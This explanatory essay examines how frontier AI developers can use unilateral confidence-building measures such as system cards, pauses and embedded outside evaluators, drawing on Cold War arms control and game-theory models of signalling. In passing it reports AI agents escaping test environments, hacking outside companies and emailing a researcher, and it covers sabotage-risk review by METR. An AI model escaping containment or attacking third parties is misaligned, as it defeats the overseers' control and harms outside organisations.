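# Unilateral confidence-building measures in AI development, and when early voluntary adoption by a few firms has strategic value

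## What a unilateral confidence-building measure is

A confidence-building measure is an action meant to reduce a rival's uncertainty or fear about one's capabilities, conduct or intentions. The term comes from Cold War diplomacy, where it covered measures such as direct lines between capitals and advance notice of troop exercises. More recently, researchers and officials have applied it to artificial intelligence, especially to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A measure is unilateral when whoever takes it has no binding promise that anyone else will do the same. For example, a company might publish its own safety tests, let outsiders examine its systems or delay a model, even though its rivals remain free to do none of these things.

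How much a unilateral confidence-building measure can achieve depends a good deal on why the developers are racing. If two developers are racing because each fears the other, reassurance could slow them both. If each wants to win regardless of what the other does, reassurance would slow only the developer that offers it.

### From the hotline to the system card

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line between their leaders in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which included rules on notifying each other of naval exercises. The term "confidence-building measure" came later, with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to voluntarily announce major military activities, exchange information about them and let others observe them. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial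 Intelligence*, Puscas's study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how the Stockholm Document of 1986 made these measures verifiable and how the Vienna Document of 1990 included on-site inspections and annual exchanges of military information.

The United Nations keeps a repository of confidence-building measures that have been tried. *Military confidence building measures*, the repository's guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists five categories: communication and coordination, observation and verification, military constraint, training and education, and cooperation and integration. Its definition covers unilateral procedures as well as bilateral and multilateral ones.

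In 2023 OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on possible equivalents for AI models. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), keep the UN scheme's headings of communication, observation and cooperation, drop constraint and training, and add transparency. Participants named seven measures under these four headings and openly acknowledged the weak points.

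| Measure | How it works | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | States ask each other who, or what, caused an incident | The other side may not answer, as when China's military refused a US call during the February 2023 balloon crisis |
| Incident sharing | Developers or states report failures and near misses | Nobody has settled what counts as an incident |
| Model, transparency and system cards | The developer publishes a model's intended uses, limits and test results | Outsiders have trouble verifying the results |
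| Content provenance and watermarks | Embedded marks or records identify AI-made content | Bad actors can remove or forge watermarks |
| Collaborative red teaming | Several parties probe a model together for dangerous abilities | Export controls on weapons information complicate the work |
| Table-top exercises | Officials and developers rehearse a crisis | Low trust makes even a simulation hard to organise |
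| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Developers exchange tests, for example of requests a model should refuse | Refusals cover only dangers that people have already discovered |

The leading developers now publish a system card with most major models. Red teaming by outsiders before release is also common, and many image generators mark their output. Incident sharing is less consistent, and much still depends on what each company decides to disclose. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Hotlines and joint exercises for AI crises are even less established.

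None of the measures on the workshop's list requires a developer to limit its own activities. Puscas similarly finds that states in multilateral talks have agreed to constraint measures less often than to transparency or cooperation measures, and that they have accepted constraints mostly in bilateral or regional agreements that tie the limit to a duty to notify. The Stockholm Document, for example, limited the number of troops in military activities and tied that limit to prior notice.

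### Disclosing, admitting inspection, holding back

For AI developers it helps to sort the steps by what the company gives up: private information, control over who looks inside, or speed.

Disclosure is usually the easiest measure to adopt, and it relies on others trusting the discloser's word. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, have standard forms for declaring laboratories, vaccine plants and defence research, but according to Puscas, submissions have been scant and inconsistent. Some states have also filed wrong information because they rushed or their agencies coordinated poorly, which adds to the doubts the forms are meant to settle.

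A developer that allows inspection offers firmer assurance through verification, in which someone else checks that a claim about its conduct or systems is true. Anthropic's September 2026 pledge to admit outside evaluators is a step of this kind.

Holding back means delaying a release, limiting a training run or pausing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July 2026 breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Rivals cannot easily see such a pause because training happens in private. A company that wants credit for restraint will probably also have to disclose information or give outsiders access.

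A developer can take any of these steps with or without conditions. It acts unilaterally when it publishes a system card and asks for nothing in return. Reciprocal measures involve an exchange, like the naval notifications of 1972. A company can offer one by making a conditional commitment, which takes effect or stays in force only if named others do the same. Treaty-based measures add a legal duty, such as the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe's requirement to exchange military data.

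In practice, unilateral measures are not always distinct from agreements. Puscas observes that governments come to expect compliance with long-standing voluntary practices, and have reacted sternly when a state abruptly dropped one. A unilateral step that a company repeats for years may likewise acquire some of the force of an agreement. She also argues that the parties must develop the procedures behind a measure jointly if it is to create trust. A company that designs its own disclosure may therefore fail to address its rivals' concerns.

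There is also the matter of who is watching. Cold War measures had one main audience, the opposing state. An AI developer has at least four:

- Rival firms want to know whether they can afford to slow down.
- The home government wants to know how dangerous the models are and whether it should write rules.
- Foreign governments worry about what the developer's home state might do with a lead.
- The public wants to know whether anyone has the technology under control.

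One step rarely satisfies every audience. A system card may be enough for a customer, but a foreign defence ministry would be right to discount it because, as Shoker and colleagues point out, adversaries have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do.

### Two kinds of race

Game theory provides a concise way to describe when reassurance can work. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose either to hold back or to race. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. How each developer ranks the outcomes matters more than the size of the payoffs.

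The first table is a prisoner's dilemma. Its payoffs come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to represent the outlook of people who favour racing.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each instead of the 3 each they would have gotten if both had held back.

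Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race in which everybody cuts corners raises the risks of preventive war and of losing control of the technology. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the losers for long, since rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres, so they lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3. Racing while a rival is cautious then has no higher payoff than being cautious too. Lowering the lone racer's payoff by one more point breaks the tie and produces an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

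| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A prefers to hold back if B holds back (a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and to race if B races (1 rather than 0). It is stable for both sides to hold back or for both to race, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. Which outcome occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

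Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. In the assurance game, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing, so holding back is better once *p* exceeds one half. Evidence that raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore changes A's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from holding back and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, from racing. Racing is better by 2 − *p*, which is still 1 when A is certain that B will hold back, so reassurance cannot change A's choice. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, could do that.

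Which table fits AI is disputed. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states racing to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, are in an assurance game. Its reasoning is that a technology powerful enough to give its owner decisive military superiority is also dangerous enough, through war or loss of control, that each state would rather nobody built it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more conditional answer. In its model, two states either pause or race, and racing carries an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The result depends mainly on how bad each state believes losing control would be compared with the gain from winning. If the perceived harm is low, both race, especially when they are close to parity. This world, called Preemption, includes the prisoner's dilemma. When the perceived harm is higher, there is a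 region called Trust, where signals of intention decide the outcome.

In another region, called Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races anyway because it sees a chance to overtake. This case is awkward for a leading developer considering moving first, since the laggard already believes the leader's restraint is real and races partly for that reason.

Both tables describe a single choice, whereas firms can watch each other and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, build a model in which two profit-maximising firms set their speed of development continuously, between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety. The question is whether the firms can sustain pacing, meaning that they deliberately slow gains in capability so that safety work can keep up.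 Write α for the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β for the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and λ for the effective hazard, a summary of the disaster risk that racing brings. The model then has three regimes:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent joint pacing is not.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
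- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not.

The middle regime resembles the assurance game. The lowest regime is not a prisoner's dilemma, but reassurance fails there too, because the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together and so have no shared preference for restraint.

One of the paper's worked examples shows how much profit a leader loses by slowing down alone. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is set at 0.9, inside the middle regime. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival never slows, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. It would have earned 0.3448 by racing from the start. The loss is only about 1.5 per cent, but a firm that cares only about profit will still choose to race. If the rival is willing to slow down too, the same slowdown leads to lasting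 restraint by both.

Disclosure also matters in the model, because firms see the AI models their rivals release but not the ones they keep in-house. Fudenberg and Koh show that, over a middle range of risk, pacing survives only if the delay between building an AI model and revealing it stays below a certain limit. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before anyone can respond.

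### The problem of moving alone

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and by September the number had grown to more than 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They turned to government because they saw each company and each country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration.

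The signatories were a small minority of staff. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that puts them at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. But they included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. Elon Musk's xAI was absent.

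The letter does not establish that the situation is a classic prisoner's dilemma, as Axios described it. A developer that holds back alone gets 0 in both tables, so the complaint about competitive pressure fits either game. Signing is also consistent with both, since players in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome an enforced deal that gave them 3 instead of 2. Telling the games apart requires knowing what OpenAI or Anthropic would do if it were sure that the others had slowed, which can't be learned from a petition. The fear of China complicates matters further, because an American company might trust its American rivals completely and still expect a Chinese company to race.

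The employees had looked to government for the tools, but in September the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on the companies to work together. Their letter, on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), described coordinated pacing as likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

As of December 2026, developers have made voluntary pledges, some laws require disclosure, and the United States and China are in talks, but no international system verifies how anyone develops AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged many of the ideal technical methods not yet feasible, though they thought that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, could often substitute for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) links the shortage of rules and of verified compliance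 to lower safety standards, and says that American and Chinese lawmakers appear to be backing away from more ambitious regulation of large-scale AI because each government fears falling behind the other.

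## How a one-sided step can change a rival's expectations

In an assurance game, a developer holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same. Two developers may both be willing to return restraint and still race, because neither can see that the other is willing. Declaring that willingness doesn't help much, since a developer that planned to race would say the same thing. Scholars of international relations have worked on this problem since the Cold War, and their usual answer is a costly signal, an action that a trustworthy party is more willing to take than an untrustworthy one because the untrustworthy party would lose more by taking it.

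"Trustworthy" here means only that a developer has the payoffs of the assurance game, so it would rather hold back alongside its rival than race ahead alone. An untrustworthy developer has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and would take advantage of a rival's restraint.

### What one step does to a rival's belief

Suppose a rival thinks a developer is trustworthy with probability 0.4. If the rival cooperates, for example by slowing its own work, it gains 2 if the developer returns the favour and loses 3 if the developer exploits it. If the rival carries on as before, it gains and loses nothing. If the probability that the developer is trustworthy is *t*, the expected value of cooperating is 2*t* − 3(1 − *t*), or 5*t* − 3, which is positive only when *t* is above 0.6. At 0.4 the rival expects to lose 1 by cooperating, so it carries on as before.

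Now suppose the developer opens its records to an outside inspector, a step that 90 per cent of trustworthy developers and 30 per cent of untrustworthy ones would take. Out of 100 developers like this one, 40 are trustworthy and 60 are not, so 36 trustworthy developers and 18 untrustworthy ones would take the step. Since 36 of these 54 adopters are trustworthy, the rival raises its estimate of the probability that the developer is trustworthy from 0.4 to 0.67, and it cooperates.

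If the step is so easy that 80 per cent of untrustworthy developers would take it, 48 of them take it along with the 36 trustworthy ones. The rival then puts the chance that the developer is trustworthy at only 36 in 84, or 0.43, and does not cooperate. The developer may be just as sincere as before, but its step no longer sets it apart from untrustworthy developers.

How much the rival's trust rises depends on the percentage of trustworthy developers who would take the step, divided by the percentage of untrustworthy developers who would. This ratio is 3 when 30 per cent of untrustworthy developers would take the step and about 1.1 when 80 per cent would. Raising the rival's belief that the developer is trustworthy from 0.4 to above 0.6 requires a ratio above 2.25, which means that fewer than 40 per cent of untrustworthy developers would take the step. If a more suspicious rival starts at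 0.2, passing 0.6 requires a ratio above 6.

Declining to open records also gives rivals information. With the original percentages, 4 trustworthy and 42 untrustworthy developers decline, so a rival that sees a developer decline should lower its estimate of the probability that the developer is trustworthy from 0.4 to about 0.09. This holds only if the developer clearly could have opened its records and chose not to.

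Nobody has measured these percentages for AI developers. People instead argue about them indirectly, by debating how much a developer would give up by taking a step and which developers would accept that loss.

### Four ways to make a step costly

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can back up a claim. Leaders sink costs when they incur them up front, for example by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they don't follow through, typically because voters at home would punish them.

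Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that the distinction combines two questions: when the sender incurs the cost, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Separating them gives two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due in the future whether or not the sender keeps its word. The sender incurs reducible costs up front but can recover part of them by keeping its word.

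In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in its report *Decoding Intentions*. Its examples of sunk costs include large investments in facilities for testing models. These are probably a fairly weak signal from a very rich company, which could afford the facilities whether or not it meant to act on the test results.

Public commitments to test models constrain a company if someone would notice a breach and penalize the company for it. Keeping a commitment can also bring penalties. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company, as The Next Web reported. A company that did not take its usage limits seriously would probably have given way.

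CSET's examples of instalment costs include sustained verification of AI systems and accounting for how data centres use their chips. The sender has to keep these measures going, so it can also stop them. CSET's report also put Anthropic's early restraint in this group. The company had a version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but did not release it until March 2023. According to NDTV, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2026 that the company had wanted to avoid setting off a race and that it lost its market lead because of the delay. Rivals could not see what Anthropic was giving up at the time, which made the delay a flawed signal, and the race started anyway.

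Research into how models arrive at their outputs is an example of a reducible cost. A developer that intends to fix the dangerous behaviour it finds recoups the expense through safer products, while one that intends to ignore the findings recoups less. The second developer may still benefit, because the same research can make models more capable.

Real steps usually combine these costs. A company that invites an outside evaluator to work in its offices sinks money into secure access and pays for staff time in instalments. If it also publicly promises to let the evaluator publish, it ties its hands.

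Quek tested how people respond to each kind of cost in experiments on 1,707 American adults. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost to X of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
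| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Low-cost signals were no more convincing than free ones when the costs were sunk, tied-hands or instalment costs. The small dips in the table are within statistical noise. Even high instalment costs did not clearly make a signal more convincing than a free one, perhaps because people discount future costs. Only reducible costs raised credibility at every cost level. If this carries over to AI, a developer with a small budget for reassurance should spend it on measures that pay off only if it behaves well.

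Quek tested threats, and the result may not carry over to reassurance, which people seem to find harder to believe. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as a credible sign of hostility, but did not take the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory.

### Choosing the size of the first step

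Untrustworthy developers will copy a trivial step, and even trustworthy developers won't dare to take a step that would ruin them if a rival took advantage of it. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) showed that reassurance can work between these extremes, as long as trustworthy actors will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) presents a two-round version of Kydd's model and a laboratory test of it. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, see what the other did, and then choose again. Each knows its own type but not the other's. The second-round payoffs are as follows.

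| Second-round outcome | Trustworthy player gets | Untrustworthy player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

The first-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by a factor *s*, the size of the first step. Suppose everyone knows that trustworthy players cooperate in the first round and untrustworthy ones do not. Would an untrustworthy player do better by posing as trustworthy?

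Posing lowers the poser's first-round payoff by *s*, from 2*s* to *s* if its partner cooperates and from 0 to −*s* if its partner defects. In the second round, a trustworthy partner is fooled into cooperating, and the poser gets 2. Since the partner is trustworthy with probability *t*, the expected reward is 2*t*, and posing stops being worthwhile once *s* is greater than 2*t*.

A trustworthy player that cooperates in the first round gains *s* in that round and another 2 in the second if its partner is trustworthy, but loses *s* if its partner is untrustworthy. Its expected gain is *t*(*s* + 2) − (1 − *t*)*s*. When *t* is below one half, this is positive if *s* is less than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

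The first step, *s*, should therefore be larger than 2*t* and smaller than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). That range is 0.67 to 2 if *t* is one third, 0.4 to 0.67 if *t* is 0.2, and only 0.2 to 0.25 if *t* is 0.1. So in theory a first step of the right size always exists, however deep the mistrust. But the less the players trust each other, the smaller the step has to be and the easier it is to misjudge.

Yoder and Haynes collected 8,046 observations from 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played this game for money. They set the chance that a player was trustworthy at one third, one half or two thirds, and varied *s* from 0.2 to 2. The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd expected. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves when *s* was 0.2, but nearly 85 per cent when it was 2. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the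 first step was of medium size.

Two trustworthy players cooperated much less often than they should have, though. Across all levels of trust, their best rate of second-round cooperation was just over 40 per cent. Even with high initial trust, it peaked at 54 per cent. With low trust, they failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the first step was a sensible size.

Much of the failure seems to have come from undue pessimism. Even when cooperating in the first round had the higher expected payoff, trustworthy players defected 43.4 per cent of the time, and it cost them money. In one high-trust condition, the expected payoff was 91 cents for cooperating at the start and 65 cents for defecting. The defectors also guessed their partners' type correctly less often than the cooperators did, 65 per cent of the time compared with 79 per cent.

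Chief executives and ministers may reason more carefully than students playing for small sums, but there are reasons to expect similar problems outside the laboratory. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, argue that people accept signals that fit their existing beliefs and dismiss those that don't. In a large experiment on judging an adversary's resolve, Kertzer and other co-authors found that groups revised their beliefs less than individuals did after receiving new information. Companies and governments mostly decide in groups. A rival that should raise its estimate from 0.4 to 0.67 may well stop at 0.5 and keep racing.

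### Osgood's graduated initiatives

If one step is not enough, a developer can take several. In the example above, the rival's estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.43 after one step with a ratio of 3, and to 0.69 after a second step with the same ratio. This assumes that the second step provides independent evidence. If every developer willing to fake the first step would also fake the second, the rival learns nothing more from the second.

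Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, worked out a strategy of this kind for the Cold War in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. His main rules were these:

- Announce each step in advance, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
- Invite the other side to respond, but leave it to choose how.
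- Carry out the step on schedule, even if the other side has promised nothing.
- Make the step unambiguous and open to checking.
- Continue for a considerable time without a response.
- Take bigger risks as the other side reciprocates.
- Never give up the ability to retaliate, and meet aggression with a proportionate response.

Unlike tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other side's last move, GRIT keeps offering cooperation for a while after a rebuff. This matters when both sides are already racing, because two tit-for-tat players who start by defecting will defect indefinitely.

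The laboratory evidence comes mostly from prisoner's dilemma games against a simulated opponent. Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, had 96 people play three blocks of rounds. The simulated opponent cooperated half the time in the first block and always in the last. In the middle block, it either kept cooperating half the time, as a control, or announced and carried out a conciliatory strategy with some retaliation. Subjects chose before, after or at the same time as their opponent, which varied how exposed they were to exploitation.

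Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, varied the wording of the announcement. Their 48 subjects played 30 rounds. After the tenth, some received a note offering to cooperate if they did, some received a note promising to cooperate unconditionally, and the rest received no note. Across the wider series of experiments by Lindskold and his colleagues at Ohio University, announcing a cooperative intention raised cooperation, and repeated conciliatory acts built trust.

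Other experiments have tested how firm GRIT needs to be. In a game with 120 subjects and six possible choices per round, adding tit-for-tat to GRIT brought no advantage. In another experiment, the simulated opponent first answered subjects' penalties with varying degrees of retaliation and then began promising cooperation. Subjects were more cooperative at first if the opponent had matched their penalties exactly, but the effect faded, presumably because the opponent let them exploit its later promises without consequence.

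These results support Osgood's basic idea more than they support its use between AI companies. The subjects had little at stake, and the simulated opponent in Lindskold's games became fully cooperative, so trusting it was justified. An AI company has no assurance that a rival who takes a first step will go on to cooperate fully.

Osgood also assumes that each step is small enough for whoever takes it to survive if the other side exploits it. Pausing a training run for two weeks meets this condition better than publishing a valuable technique, which a developer can never take back. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage suggests sharing information a little at a time, tit for tat, as trust grows. This is more cautious than GRIT, and it makes sense for disclosures that could help a competitor. For steps that give little away, such as admitting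 an inspector with a duty to protect trade secrets, a developer has less to lose by following Osgood's more patient approach.

### Three one-sided steps in arms control

Governments have tried unilateral steps with much more at stake than any laboratory subject had. Three well-known cases turned out very differently.

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. He extended the halt several times, but the United States carried out more than twenty tests before the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987.

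The Reagan administration gave several reasons for continuing nuclear tests when the Soviet Union stopped. It said that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of tests and so was giving up little. By that reasoning, an untrustworthy government would have stopped too. The administration also doubted that instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect small explosions, though they could easily detect large ones. In 1986 Moscow let private American scientists set up seismometers near its main test site. But the administration also argued that the United States needed to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. That argument applied whatever the Soviet Union did, so better signals from Moscow could not have answered it.

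The halt had more effect in Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests as long as the Soviet Union did not resume testing, but it dropped this demand before the Reykjavik summit that October. Kydd attributes the eventual change of mind in Washington to larger sacrifices, such as the Soviet withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe. A Soviet leader intent on expansion would have been very unlikely to give up eastern Europe just to appear cooperative.

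The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 went much better. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took bombers off alert and called on the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Gorbachev answered eight days later with a closely matching list and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Boris Yeltsin extended the Soviet pledges on Russia's behalf in January 1992.

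Bush followed several of Osgood's rules, whether or not he had them in mind. He announced the measures publicly, invited a response and acted without waiting for one. But the circumstances were unusually favorable. The two governments had signed a major treaty on long-range weapons that July, so trust was already fairly high. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, leaving American short-range weapons in Europe with few plausible targets. And after the failed coup in Moscow in August, both governments had reason to fear losing control of Soviet warheads. Gorbachev might have wanted to bring those warheads home even if he had learned nothing new about American intentions.

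The initiatives were weak on verification because they gave neither side a right to inspect the other's stocks. The United States announced in July 1992 that it had completed its withdrawals, and Russia brought tactical warheads back from the other former Soviet republics that year. It is still uncertain how many warheads Russia destroyed, and American officials later accused it of failing to keep all of its promises.

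Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is the most troubling of these cases. On 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence, and early in 1970 he extended the policy to toxins. The step seemed to succeed at first. In 1971 the Soviet Union stopped insisting that chemical and biological weapons be banned together, and in 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

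The Soviet Union then built up a secret biological weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their work better. They could not easily have checked, because the convention had no inspection system and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

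Nixon's advisers saw little military value in biological weapons for a country with nuclear ones, so the United States gave up little by renouncing them. The renunciation may still have been worth making, since it saved money, helped produce a treaty and made it harder for other countries to justify such weapons. But it seems to have failed completely to reassure the people running the Soviet programme. The Soviet signature on the treaty was also misleading, because an untrustworthy government gave up almost nothing by signing a ban that nobody could check.

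Three cases chosen for their fame can't show how often unilateral steps work, but they suggest that being able to check a step isn't enough to make a rival reciprocate. The White House did not respond to the test halt, which was the easiest step to observe, while Moscow responded quickly to the 1991 initiatives with hardly any checking. Real reciprocation came when the other side had its own reasons to want the result. Checking still matters for telling real reciprocation from false, which the United States could not do with Soviet biological weapons for two decades. A frontier AI developer faces a similar problem when a rival announces a matching pause.

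### The charge of marketing

American officials dismissed Gorbachev's test halt as propaganda, and AI companies face a commercial version of the same charge. It became especially pressing in September 2026, when Amodei published proposals for regulating and pacing AI as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and four leading American developers endorsed a potential pause. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported expectations that Anthropic would seek $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. The technology investor Gavin Baker accepted that Amodei was sincere but said that the moves "would be good for his business over the long-term". Even a rival who finds Amodei convincing may notice that a cynical executive would have acted the same way, because untrustworthy developers will also want to take a step that brings in customers and investors. In the earlier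 example, that pushes the share of untrustworthy developers who take the step from 30 per cent towards 80 and leaves the rival's confidence in the developer at 0.43.

Holding a model back is open to the same doubt. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* describes the 244-page system card that Anthropic published on 7 April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic gave about 50 vetted partners access so that defenders could prepare for the danger. The company presumably lost sales, but it also told the world that it had built something too powerful to sell, which could help a developer's reputation more than most advertisements. The Next Web reported that an early version had escaped from its test environment and emailed the supervising researcher, a disclosure that a rival could read as candour or as a boast.

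Olson notes that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and the investor Bill Gurley have both raised a related complaint, that a slowdown would freeze the leaders' advantage. The objection is strong against a joint pause or a law that the leading companies help to write, but much weaker against a leader that slows down alone, because that lets its competitors catch up. On this count, a unilateral step is more believable than a call for everyone to stop.

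A step that benefits a company commercially can still signal that the company is trustworthy, provided that an untrustworthy company would expect to lose by taking it. Admitting outside evaluators who are free to publish bad news can be such a step. Suppose that admitting an evaluator brings any developer good publicity worth 1, and that a damning report would do it harm worth 4. A trustworthy developer thinks the chance of such a report is 0.1, so it expects to gain 0.6. An untrustworthy developer has more to hide and puts the chance at 0.6, so it expects to lose 1.4. Only the trustworthy developer admits the evaluator. If developers can remove whatever they dislike from the report, no damning report appears, both types gain 1, and a rival learns nothing from the step.

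A share sale makes good publicity more valuable and a scandal more damaging, because investors are deciding what to pay. If publicity were worth 3 in the example and a damning report still did 4 in damage, the untrustworthy developer would take the risk. If the damage also rose to 12, it would not. So the timing of Anthropic's proposals is a fair reason to discount its essays and endorsements, which carry little risk of exposure. It is a weaker reason to discount an evaluator's access, as long as the evaluator can publish what it finds.

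The strength of the signal also depends on who the evaluator is. Anthropic has pointed to METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, as a possible choice, and sceptics object to the financial and personal ties between the two. According to Olson, many safety research organisations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, accept free use of their models and take money from funders focused on existential risk. The signal weakens if a rival suspects that such an evaluator would be lenient, even though these ties don't prove that it would be. In the example, cutting the untrustworthy developer's chance of a damning report from 0.6 to 0.2 turns its expected loss of 1.4 into an expected gain of 0.2, so it lets the evaluator in too. A developer could meet part of the objection by letting its rivals help choose the evaluator.

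## Admitting outside evaluators into a company

How far an outside evaluator can reassure a rival depends on the terms of access. Anthropic and OpenAI spent the autumn of 2026 negotiating these terms with several research organisations. Both companies had promised to admit embedded evaluators, who belong to outside organisations but work inside a developer with continuing access to its staff, systems and records. This is the fullest inspection that frontier developers have yet volunteered for. Anthropic gave six people from METR roughly the same access as its own risk staff, while OpenAI gave four organisations narrower assignments and kept more control over whom they could question.

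### Reviews from the outside

METR had been checking Anthropic's safety claims for more than a year by then. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on sabotage risk, the chance that a model acting against its developer's intentions would contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and asked METR to review the argument.

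On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team the complete draft as well as the version it planned to publish, which contained redactions, meaning that Anthropic had removed specified information. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team assessed these cuts by four criteria:

- how much Anthropic had removed and of what kind
- whether its public reasons for the cuts were sound
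- whether the cuts struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether the missing information mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had removed details of how it filters data, trains models and conducts research. METR found the cuts small and justified, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in the text. But METR wanted readers to know more about how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between Opus 4 and an earlier model. Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. METR could not directly verify the estimate.

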